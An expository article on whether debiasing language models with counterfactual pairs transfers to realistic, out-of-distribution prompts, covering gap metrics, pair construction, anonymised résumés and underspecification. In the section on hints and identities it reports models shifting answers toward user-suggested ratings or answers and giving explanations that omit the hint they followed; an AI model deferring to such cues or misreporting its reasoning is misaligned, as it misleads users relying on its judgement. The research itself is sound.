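# Whether debiasing trained on counterfactual pairs holds on out-of-distribution prompts

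## Counterfactual pairs and the question of transfer

A counterfactual pair is two prompts that differ only in one feature that should not change the answer. Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide which applicants to interview, and submits one application twice, first under the name Todd Baker and then under Darnell Baker, changing nothing else. An unbiased model gives both applications the same chance of an interview, while a bias toward either name shows up as a difference in interview rates over many such pairs.

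Race in this example is a protected attribute, a characteristic that should not affect the decision. The feature that differs can also be a cue, which is text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B" at the end of an exam question. Developers use both kinds of pair to measure a bias and then to reduce it, by training the model or editing its internal computations until it treats both versions alike. Real users send single prompts, such as a long résumé with a job description attached, where the applicant's race may show only in the name of a college. Debiasing transfers if the reduction in bias persists on prompts like these, which differ systematically from the pairs developers used to achieve it.

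### Where the bias comes from and what developers can change

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it inherits social biases at this stage, as Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) note in *BiasGRPO*. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, for instance prompts paired with the answers a developer wants. Reinforcement learning with a reward model doesn't require such answers. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

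Developers can also leave the training alone and change a model's activations while it runs. Activations are the vectors of numbers the model computes at each layer as it reads a prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025) explain in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that high-level concepts often correspond to a consistent direction in the space of these vectors. Researchers usually find the direction for, say, gender by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts about women and on prompts about men. They can then shift an activation along that direction before the next layer uses it.

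### Measuring the gap

The counterfactual gap is the average difference in the model's output between the two sides of a set of pairs. For $N$ pairs, with $f(x_i)$ the output on one side of pair $i$ and $f(x_i')$ the output on the other,

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i) - f(x_i')\bigr).$$

*Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) uses this signed form. It adds a favourable or an unfavourable statement about the teacher to transcripts of US classroom lessons, then averages the resulting differences in the models' ratings. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) instead averages the absolute differences $|f(x_i) - f(x_i')|$.

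If a model favours Todd by 10 points in half the pairs and Darnell by 10 points in the other half, the average signed gap is 0 and the average absolute gap is 10. But the absolute gap also counts every small variation in the output as a difference. Either gap has to be compared with the effect of harmless rewording, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?*.

Relative reduction is the share of the original gap that an intervention removes, measured on the same prompts before and after:

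$$R = 1 - \frac{|G_{\text{after}}|}{|G_{\text{before}}|}.$$

Suppose a developer debiases a hiring model on name-swapped applications. On pairs held out of training, the gap in interview rates falls from 12 percentage points to 1, so $R = 1 - 1/12$, or 92%. On realistic applications, with full job descriptions and race visible only through colleges and clubs, the gap falls from 10 points to 7, so $R = 1 - 7/10$, or 30%. Both figures are correct, but a developer who reports only the 92% leaves out the 7-point gap that remains on the kind of application people actually submit. Calculating $R$ as $1 - 7/12$ would give 42%, which is meaningless because the two gaps come from different prompts.

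A relative reduction also needs a control. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. The paper's training method cut that excess from 23 points to 3, a reduction of 86%. But the excess also fell from 23 points to 16, or by about 28%, in a control model that had no debiasing training and was fine-tuned only on its own ordinary answers, with no cues in the data.

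### Counterfactual fairness, and its move to text

The idea behind the pairs is older than language models of this kind. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, take a person whose protected attribute $A$ has the value $a$, and let $X$ stand for the other observed facts about that person. Write $q_y(b)$ for the probability, given all of these facts, that the predictor would return outcome $y$ if $A$ were set to $b$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

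$$q_y(a') = q_y(a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every value $a'$ the attribute can take. Setting $A$ to a new value leaves the person's background factors $U$, which the attribute does not cause, as they were, but everything the attribute does cause changes along with it.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate how demanding that last condition is with the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by car colour without looking at race will overcharge them, because the same driver might well have bought a car of another colour had he belonged to another race. Leaving the attribute out ("fairness through unawareness") therefore does not secure fairness.

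Swapping the name on an application is a much smaller change. Kusner and colleagues describe randomised names in job applications as an intervention on the perception of race, which is one aspect of race. An applicant of a different race might also have had a different school, neighbourhood or first job, but changing Todd to Darnell leaves all of these the same.

Garg and colleagues applied this narrower form of the idea to classifiers that flag toxic comments. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. For each comment $x$, they used a list of identity words to generate a set $\Phi(x)$ of versions with those words swapped. A classifier $f$ is fair in their sense if $|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$ for every comment $x$ and every $x'$ in $\Phi(x)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance.

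They concede that this captures only part of counterfactual fairness. "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" make a sensible pair, but swapping a single word can't turn one into the other. Some swaps should also change the answer. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier should not score them alike. The goal is selectivity, which means ignoring a feature where it is irrelevant and still using it where it is relevant.

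The same construction is now used for open-ended answers. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) write a pair as the same template $T$ and content $C$ with two attribute values, $x = T(C, a)$ and $x' = T(C, a')$. They ask for similar advice, assumptions and tone in the two responses, but allow the wording to differ. They labelled 1,737 of their 2,582 pairs as calling for the same response and 379 as calling for different ones (a request for notable female filmmakers, for example). For the remaining 466, they considered either approach reasonable.

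### Why held-out pairs are still in-distribution

Developers normally test on pairs they kept out of training. Held-out pairs from the same procedure are still in-distribution, so this guards against memorisation but not against a rule that depends on something all the pairs have in common. Say a program writes 1,000 applications from ten templates and forty first names, and a developer trains on 800 of them. The other 200 have the same templates, the same names, roughly the same length and the same closing question. A model that had learned to ignore whatever follows the label "Name:" would pass the test perfectly but could still react to a women's chess club further down the page.

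Demir and colleagues carefully divided their dataset into four parts, keeping all pairs derived from one source conversation together so that near-copies could not appear on both sides of the split. But a single pipeline made every pair, with one language model inserting or replacing an explicit description (black or white, female or male) and another reviewing the result. The held-out questions are therefore new, but they contain the same kind of signal as the training data. For evidence beyond that, Demir and colleagues had to use benchmarks that other researchers had built.

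Out-of-distribution prompts differ systematically from the training pairs, for example in signal, format, context or task. Even a small difference can matter. Garg and colleagues trained classifiers to give equal scores when any of 35 identity words replaced another, then tested them on identity words outside that set. They measured the score gaps for both sets of words on non-toxic comments from a single forum, and the task was the same.

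| Identity words | Gap, baseline | Gap, strongest pairing | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.140 | 0.002 | 99% |
| Held out | 0.091 | 0.076 | 16% |

Chua and colleagues saw a milder drop in effectiveness when the cue changed. Their training reduced bias by 86% on new tasks with the same kind of cue as in training, and by an average of 37% on eight other kinds of bias.

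### Removal, suppression and erasure

A model can be in quite different states and still show a gap near zero on one set of prompts. Removal means that the unwanted influence on outputs is gone across all the prompts the claim covers. Suppression means that something hides or blocks the influence on some prompts, while the process that produces it still works on others. Erasure means that the attribute can no longer be read from the model's internal states.

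The car insurer example illustrates removal. Suppose, in a linear model, that the preference for red is $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ and the accident rate is $\gamma U$, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggressive driving. An insurer that knows both colour and race can predict $\gamma(X - \alpha A)/\beta$, which equals $\gamma U$. If the causal model is right, changing any customer's race changes $X$ and $\alpha A$ by the same amount, so the premium stays the same. Removal therefore does not require erasure, since race is still an explicit input to the formula.

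The clearest example of suppression is a method that Garg and colleagues call blindness, which replaces every listed identity word with one placeholder before the comment reaches the classifier. The gap on listed words is therefore zero by construction, but the gap on unlisted words is 0.090, compared with 0.091 without any intervention. With blindness in place, "Some people are gay" scores 0.61 for toxicity, as do the versions with "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim", while "Some people are Christian" scores 0.16 because "Christian" was not on the list. The classifier still scores a sentence by its identity word whenever that word is not replaced. Instructions not to discriminate also look like suppression. Karvonen and Marks found that they work in simple hiring tests but fail in realistic ones.

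Researchers usually test for erasure by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations. Karvonen and Marks describe a method called LEACE that prevents any such classifier from recovering the attribute, by making the average activation identical across groups. This result is strong, but it covers only linear classifiers. Groups with the same average can still differ in spread, and the later layers of a language model are not linear, so erasure does not guarantee that the attribute has been removed. Erasure can also remove information the model needs, such as an applicant's gender when it chooses pronouns for a reference letter.

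### Hints and identities

Turpin, Michael and colleagues studied both social bias and cue-following in *Language Models Don’t Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment they added a remark such as "I think the answer is A" to reasoning problems. In another they described a Black man and a White woman, one fidgeting with their pockets and the other asking about prices, and asked who was trying to buy drugs. They then swapped the two behaviours. In the example they print, GPT-3.5 named the Black man both times, citing his question about prices in one case and his fidgeting in the other. The two experiments need different counterfactuals, because adding a hint should not change the answer, whereas swapping the evidence should change an answer that rests on it. In both, the model's stated reasoning is of little help in finding the bias. Of 426 explanations that supported answers in line with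 an added hint or pattern, only one mentioned it.

Nam and Demszky measured the effects of hints and of race and gender on the same scale. When GPT-5 rated classroom management from 1 to 7, its ratings were 2.26 points higher if the user had stated a high rating rather than a low one. They were 0.16 points lower if the teacher was described as a White woman rather than a Black man. Asking twice with no added context changed the rating by 0.03 points. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues trace stereotypes and structural biases, such as a preference for answers in a certain position, to a common source, spurious correlations in the input. They also say that methods aimed at one kind of bias often make the other worse. If the two kinds do share a source, evidence about whether debiasing transfers for hints has some bearing on whether it transfers for race and gender.

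The two differ in that a developer can delete a hint, which directly affects training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start from a clean prompt, add an irrelevant cue to make a second version, and train the model to respond to the second as it already responds to the first. This method, called consistency training, doesn't require anyone to write the correct answer. As Demir and colleagues point out, it does assume that a clean prompt exists and that the model behaves well on it.

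When the bias concerns a person's identity, there is often no neutral prompt. If two versions of an application differ only in whether the applicant is named Todd or Darnell, neither version is neutral. Making the model treat them equally does not settle which of the original treatments was right. Removing the name still leaves pronouns, clubs and colleges, and Karvonen and Marks found that a model can infer race from a college alone and become biased.

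This distinction only roughly matches the one between social bias and hints, however. In the classroom study, the teacher's race and gender came in a separate piece of context that could be deleted. Conversely, Chua and colleagues tested a bias towards answers in a certain position, which can't be deleted because every list of answers has an order. Their training left 95% of that bias in place, no better than the control, and they suspect this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore.

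## How counterfactual pairs differ from deployment prompts

Researchers make counterfactual pairs by filling in templates, swapping words in existing text, or having a language model rewrite the text. All of these methods keep most of the prompt fixed, but they tend to make unintended changes.

### Filled templates

A template is a sentence with a gap for the attribute, and a program fills the gap with one group after another. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses a typical set of 340 contexts, which combines 44 professions with five sentence frames, and 20 traits and 20 activities with three frames each. Adding markers such as "man" and "woman" turns each context into a pair. Templates can also include real material. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) takes 6,006 real job postings and makes four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in a pair are identical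 except that one has a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name.

Templates change only the marker, but the resulting sentences can be unusual. People seldom write "White president" because they mention race mainly when they think it unusual, as in "Black president". Linguists call this habit markedness. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that markedness distorts measurements of bias.

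They fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive. They then tested the models on three sets of templates, filled with adjectives for six racial groups. One template says that a cartoonist of a given race is a person who specialises in drawing cartoons, which is neutral whatever the race. For each group $X$, they calculated

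$$d(X) = \mathrm{FPR}(X) - \overline{\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}(X)$ is the rate at which a model wrongly gives sentences about that group a particular label, and $\overline{\mathrm{FPR}}$ is the average of this rate over the groups.

On one template set, most models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative significantly more often than average. On that set and the cartoonist set, every model also wrongly labelled them as positive less often than average. Kohankhaki and colleagues measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, averaged over the three template sets. The gap ranged from 2 percentage points in Llama-3-8B to 21 in Llama-2-13B for wrong "negative" labels, and from 9 to 15 points for wrong "positive" labels. These figures cover all six groups, but the White group had the highest or lowest error rate in 58% of the "negative"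 comparisons and in every "positive" one.

Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern. A test that compared only Black and White versions could therefore find a small gap even though the model was treating both as unusually negative.

The pattern also appeared when the researchers prompted models without fine-tuning them, and it extended to words for heterosexual people and men, who are also usually unmarked. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), notes that GPT-3's developers had seen lower sentiment scores for text that named White people. These findings fit the markedness explanation, but Kohankhaki and colleagues call it a conjecture. Confirming it would probably require pretraining a model on text that marks every group consistently.

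A developer who closes the gap between a model's responses to "Black cartoonist" and "White cartoonist" is partly adjusting its response to a phrase that users rarely write. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing the version that names no group, such as "a CEO" beside "a White CEO". This only partly solves the problem, because "a CEO" stands for a mixture of groups.

### Word swaps in natural text

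Swapping words in text that people have already written avoids most of this artificiality. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) does this with a dictionary of gendered pairs such as he/she and actor/actress. Even these simple swaps require some grammar, because the program has to know which "her" is possessive to turn "Her teacher was proud of her" into "His teacher was proud of him".

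Names cause more trouble, because swapping the gendered words in a passage about Queen Elizabeth turns her into a king called Elizabeth. The 2018 method avoids this by leaving gendered words alone when they refer to a named person. *It's All in the Name* (2019) instead pairs male and female first names so that a program can swap them too. Other researchers skip sentences that contain names or anonymise the names, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that real text contains names, so their association with gender remains in deployment.

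*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports errors in 22 of 500 gender-swapped sentences, or 4.4%. Most were mismatched pronouns, as in a baseball report that calls the pitcher Onelki Garcia "she". The rate is low, but the errors all fall on the swapped side of the pair. A model may therefore respond differently because one version is odd, and the test will count this as a response to gender.

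### Rewriting by a language model

A language model writing a counterfactual can make the grammar agree across a whole document. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs the model to edit only the clauses that state the chosen attribute and leave every other clause unchanged. For example, to change the gender in "Person 1 is a gay man", the model should write "gay woman" and keep the sexual orientation.

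The rewriting model may still change more than one thing. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model turned a résumé headed "Geoffrey Sullivan (He/him)" into one version for Keisha Sullivan and another for Emily Sullivan, both "She/her". Comparing Keisha with Emily isolates the racial signal, but comparing either with Geoffrey also changes gender. Researchers sometimes combine cues on purpose. The matched résumés in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) vary the name, the pronouns, an opening adjective, and a phrase about leadership. An employer could reasonably care about leadership, so a gap between these versions is hard to attribute to identity alone.

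Text from a language model is also more uniform than text from people. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) generated freelancer profiles and rewrote some of them as masculine or feminine "twins". Although they added typos and varied the layout, the synthetic profiles had a vocabulary of 22,000 words, against 33,000 in a sample of the same size from the real platform. The synthetic profiles were also longer, at 142 tokens (words or parts of words) against 114, but had fewer paragraphs. Both twins share these features, so they need not distort the comparison within a pair, but they make the set of pairs less like the text a deployed system receives.

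### Seven axes of shift

Deployment prompts can depart from pairs along at least seven axes. The examples below are invented.

| Axis | Typical pair | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signal | "Name: Darnell Baker" | An anonymous résumé that lists a Tamil language society |
| 2. Surrounding context | A short profile | The profile with a job description and the employer's hiring policy |
| 3. Layout and cue position | "I believe the answer is B" on the last line | The same remark in the middle of a forwarded email |
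| 4. Task | Decide whom to interview | Write a reference letter |
| 5. Answer format | Yes or no | A page of feedback in free text |
| 6. Length and number of turns | One message of 100 words | Twenty messages and three attached files |
| 7. Language | "An experienced engineer" | "Une ingénieure expérimentée" |

A real prompt usually differs along several of these axes at once, while a test can be realistic on one axis and artificial on another. For example, the name-only hiring audit uses real job postings (axis 2) but signals race only through names (axis 1).

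The task (axis 4) can change which model looks least biased. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation, given without context, with three longer, more realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, user personas and English-learning exercises. Among seven models, the least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance.

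Answer format (axis 5) can change how much bias a model shows even when the content stays the same. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converts existing bias tests into two forms. One asks a yes/no question about a single group or statement, and the other makes the model choose between two. On one test of gender stereotypes, the strength of Llama 3.1 70B's preference, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.13 with yes/no questions and 0.75 when it had to choose. A model that passes a yes/no test may therefore still show a strong preference when a user asks it to pick between two candidates. Surrounding context (axis 2) also matters, because the difference between the formats was no longer significant when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer.

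A forced choice can also produce a gap that has little to do with identity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine models compare résumés with different ethnic cues. When the models had to pick one, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, where 1 would mean equal treatment. But the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and tended to prefer résumés with an extra section of any kind. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. The low ratio is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, though it shows how much a measured gap can depend on the permitted answers.

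In longer inputs (axis 6), a cue may have to change in many places. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) makes pairs from transcripts of customer calls. It replaces the agent's name and pronouns, or inserts new cues at natural points in the conversation. The system then checks each variant's meaning against the original and discards any variant that still fails after three retries.

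Jouanneau and colleagues found that the effect of changing a profile's gender differed widely between languages (axis 7). They tested 11 embedding models, which convert text into vectors, on ranking freelancers by how well their profiles match a project. In English, switching a profile between its masculine and feminine versions moved it by less than half a place on average. In French, Spanish and German, the average shift ranged from 80 to 525 places, depending on the model and language, although most of the movement was far below the positions a recruiter would look at.

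The two prompts in an English pair differ by a few pronouns, but in a French pair they can differ in job titles, adjectives and participles throughout. The large shifts may therefore reflect a larger edit as well as a stronger bias. Either is a problem for a debiasing method, because an invariance learned from English pronouns has to cover many more words in French.

There is no general theory of which axes matter most. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) point out in *Position: Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* that the field lacks a formal framework for reasoning about when test results will generalise to real users. For now, developers have to test each shift they care about.

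### What anonymised résumés still reveal

Most counterfactual pairs for hiring vary the applicant's name, but employers often remove names from applications. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the signals that remain. They generated one neutral résumé for each of 100 job descriptions in Singapore, then made versions of it by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. They made five versions for each of the eight combinations, which with the neutral original gave 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in all. Work history and qualifications were the same in every version of a résumé.

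Tan and colleagues then asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They measured success by macro-F1, an average over the groups of a score that is 1 when a model identifies every member correctly and includes nobody else. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score depended on the markers in the résumé as follows:

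| Markers present | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender becomes clear gradually as the other markers are added. But every résumé with any markers listed languages, so the experiment can't show whether activities and hobbies would reveal ethnicity on their own.

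To test whether other details reveal a candidate's background, Chen and Xiao wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, listing English as the only language and varying the descriptions of community work, activities and interests. The models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the subtlest cues their success ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Deleting the languages line therefore doesn't make a résumé anonymous, though how often models can identify the background depends heavily on how obvious the other cues are. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical markers, such as Bharatanatyam dance and mosque volunteering, so their near-perfect scores probably overstate what a model could infer from a typical application.

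The effect on hiring decisions is less clear than the effect on guessing. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare each marked résumé with its neutral original, with ties allowed. In gender-balanced occupations, the average win rate was 65% for Chinese-associated résumés, 61% for Caucasian, 59% for Malay and 58% for Indian. All four exceed 50%, probably in part because the neutral résumé lacked the additional section. The differences between groups are better evidence of bias. Averaged over models, the best-treated of the eight groups won 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated.

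The models also scored each résumé from 1 to 100. All 41 versions had the same qualifications, so they should have tied for the top score, but on average a group's résumés received it in only about 30% of jobs. The best and worst groups differed by 6.3 percentage points. This measure magnifies small differences, because a résumé that scores one point lower loses the top place. Such differences matter to an employer who interviews only the top scorers, but they don't mean that the scores were far apart.

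Some activities could be relevant to a job, as a robotics club might be for an engineer. To rule out this effect, Tan and colleagues also tested résumés that differed from the neutral original only in the languages line, for jobs with no stated language requirement. The Chinese-associated version had the highest win rate in all four models tested, leading the lowest group by 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points.

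Chen and Xiao found almost no comparable effect. Any common effect of ethnicity on scores was below 0.13 points out of 100, and most models shortlisted every candidate. The two studies used different countries, markers and models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model can often infer an attribute from an anonymised résumé, but that we have to measure separately whether this changes the outcome.

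### Inputs without a valid counterfactual

Some prompts have no proper counterfactual. Suppose an applicant attended a women's college, captained the women's rowing team and returned to work after maternity leave. Changing only her name and pronouns gives a man an implausible history. A more plausible version would need a different college and perhaps no career break, but those changes also alter the evidence about the applicant's qualifications.

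The same problem arises in simple tables of data. *FairLay-ML* (2024) describes a census record in which changing "Male" to "Female" leaves the person listed as a husband. In the study, 17 students were asked to construct better counterfactuals by hand. Nine found a version with a different sex and family relationship that changed the classifier's prediction, but in six of the reviews, the reviewer objected that the result was no longer close to the original. For example, one student had changed the person's education.

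*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) makes both kinds of counterfactual. The first changes only the attribute. In the second, a language model also changes whatever it infers the attribute caused. The researchers supply no causal rules, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about, for example, how sex affects a career, and any stereotypes in those assumptions become part of the test.

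Even a perfect causal model would not usually give a single answer. Let $x$ be the original text, and let $x'$ be one of the texts the same person might have produced with a different attribute. The relevant gap is then

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid x],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over all the plausible versions of $x'$. These versions may contain different jobs or degrees, so a model that responds only to qualifications can still show a gap. Someone then has to decide which of the changes should affect the answer, and that is partly a moral question.

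Researchers usually avoid such cases. *Counter-GAP* (2023), which tests whether models link pronouns to the right people, rejects a swapped text if it contradicts common knowledge, for example by changing the gender of a historical figure, or if it changes the correct answer. This makes the remaining pairs more reliable but less representative, because they are the ones in which identity is easy to separate from everything else. An applicant whose education, work and interests are all closely tied to her gender or ethnicity is less likely to appear in either the training pairs or the held-out ones.

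## Why a rule learned from pairs may fail on other prompts

A model with no gap on a set of pairs has learned some rule that produces equal answers on those pairs. Many rules would do this, and they can give quite different answers on other prompts.

### Different rules with the same paired gap

Suppose a developer trains a hiring model on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, each ending in a yes/no question, until the racial gap in its answers is zero. The model may have stopped using race altogether. It may have stopped using names but still respond to colleges and clubs that suggest race. It may treat applicants evenly when it answers yes or no, but not when a manager asks for a page of feedback. Or it may have become less responsive to everything in the application, including the qualifications. Held-out pairs of the same kind would show no gap in any of these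 cases.

Studies have found examples of most of these possibilities. Garg and colleagues warn that their training may secure fairness only for the identity words it swaps, and the small improvement they measured on held-out words supports this. Demir and colleagues found that forced-choice benchmarks miss failures that appear only in open-ended responses. The rule can also depend on where a hint appears. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that training with hints before the question usually worked much less well on hints placed after the answer options.

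D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. They found that models with equal held-out performance could behave differently on specially designed tests, even if their training differed only in the random seed. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

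With underspecification, one training run may transfer well and the next may not. A developer who tests a single debiased model on realistic prompts therefore can't assume that a retrained version will behave the same. In the more familiar case, where a spurious feature helps the model fit the training data, every run should fail in roughly the same way. But with underspecification, a model with the right rule may be among the equally good solutions, in which case choosing it need not reduce accuracy.

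An image model can give the same answer for two versions of an image while processing them differently. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in four orientations. Networks trained on rotated copies reached 94.0% accuracy, but they relied on different parts of a digit in each orientation. The match between these parts scored 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers gradually blended the digits with pictures of clothing, the networks quickly lost their invariance to rotation.

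Moskalev and colleagues then added a penalty for any difference between the outputs for an image and its rotated copy. This raised the match to 0.95, and the invariance held on images of clothing. But accuracy on the digits fell to 87.9%, apparently because the networks had become less sensitive to changes of every kind. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports a somewhat better result for training on altered copies, with the resulting invariance to rotation carrying over mildly to unfamiliar images. Both results come from image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how often language models behave this way.

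### A linear example

Let a hiring model give each applicant the score

$$S = 2q + 0.6n + 0.4c,$$

where $q$ is qualification, $n$ is $+1$ for a White-associated name and $-1$ for a Black-associated one, and $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which group the applicant's college suggests. The two kinds of name are equally common, $c$ agrees with $n$ for 80% of applicants, and $q$ is independent of both.

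Among applicants with $n = +1$, the average of $c$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Among those with $n = -1$, it is $-0.6$. Qualifications are the same on average, so the difference between the two groups' average scores in deployment is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1.2 = 1.2 + 0.48 = 1.68.$$

The developer now makes pairs that flip only $n$. If $w_n$ and $w_c$ are the weights on name and college, the gap on every pair is $2w_n$, which starts at 1.2. Training to minimise the squared gap, $4w_n^2$, brings $w_n$ to zero but leaves $w_c$ unchanged, because the squared gap doesn't depend on $w_c$. The new score is $2q + 0.4c$. The paired gap is now 0, but the deployment gap is $0.4 \times 1.2 = 0.48$, which is 71% smaller than before training.

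Further training can make this worse. Suppose the developer hides the names and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the old biased scores. The best linear estimate of $n$ from $c$ is $0.6c$, so the model replaces the missing term $0.6n$ with $0.6 \times 0.6c = 0.36c$. This raises the weight on college to $0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76$ and the deployment gap to $0.76 \times 1.2 = 0.91$.

| Model | Weight on name | Weight on college | Paired gap | Deployment gap |
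|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.68 |
| After training on name pairs | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 |
| After refitting without names | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.91 |

Statisticians call the last step omitted-variable bias. To avoid it, *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) recommends including the protected attribute when fitting the model and deleting its term afterwards. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) calls a similar approach "train then mask". In the hiring example, this would keep the weight on college at 0.4 instead of 0.76, but it would still leave the gap of 0.48 because the old scores also penalised the college directly. Reward models can have a similar problem. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting a single bias in them redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere.

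The share of a model's bias that comes from the name can be arbitrary. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) considers features so closely correlated that either can stand in for the other. Ridge regression, a common fitting method, may give each a weight of 0.5 when both are available, and a weight of 1 to either one alone. Lasso regression, another common method, may give one of them no weight. If that one were the name, name-swapped pairs would show no gap even before debiasing, although the model would be just as biased through the other feature.

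In any linear model with weights $w$, an edit that changes the input by $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Training on edits $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$ therefore imposes the equations

$$w \cdot \delta_1 = 0, \quad \dots, \quad w \cdot \delta_k = 0.$$

Counterfactual training pairs guarantee a zero gap on a new edit only if that edit is a combination of the edits in the training pairs. Swapping the college is not a combination of name swaps, so training on name pairs does not guarantee a zero gap when the college changes.

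Flipping the college along with the name in every pair can still leave some bias, because the pairs then require only that $w_n + w_c = 0$. Starting from the original weights, gradient descent would stop at $w_n = 0.1$ and $w_c = -0.1$. The deployment gap would be only 0.08, but an applicant with a White-associated name and a Black-associated college would still score 0.4 points more than one with the reverse combination, the same difference as under the original weights. Using some pairs that flip only the name and others that flip both adds the equation $w_n = 0$, which forces both weights to zero.

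### Pairs that change the correct answer

Much of the research on pairs and generalisation, especially from 2020 to 2023, was about a different kind of pair, found in counterfactually augmented data, where someone makes a small edit to an example so that its correct label changes. For example, the task might be to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence says that two children are eating a pizza, "The two children are eating something" follows, but "The two children are drinking something" contradicts it. Researchers hoped that models trained on both versions would learn which features matter and ignore the rest.

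Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a linear model to explain why the results had been mixed. In it, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Robust features $x_r$, with average $y\mu_r$, relate to the label in the same way everywhere. Spurious features $x_s$, with average $y\mu_s$ in training, may relate to it differently at test time. A model fitted by least squares uses both kinds of feature.

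Now suppose we add an edited copy of every example, with the opposite label and with $x_r$ shifted by $-2y\mu_r$, which moves its mean to that of the opposite class. The edit leaves $x_s$ unchanged, so each value of $x_s$ appears once with each label. It therefore no longer predicts the label, and its weight falls to zero. This outcome is ideal only if the edits change every robust feature. If they change only some, the remaining robust features also appear once with each label, and their weights fall to zero too.

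This loss can outweigh the benefit. Suppose all features have unit variance around their averages, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, and the edited features account for a quarter of the squared length of $\mu_r$. On test data where the spurious features are uninformative, the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and the ideal model's is then 0.30, compared with 0.17 without any edited examples.

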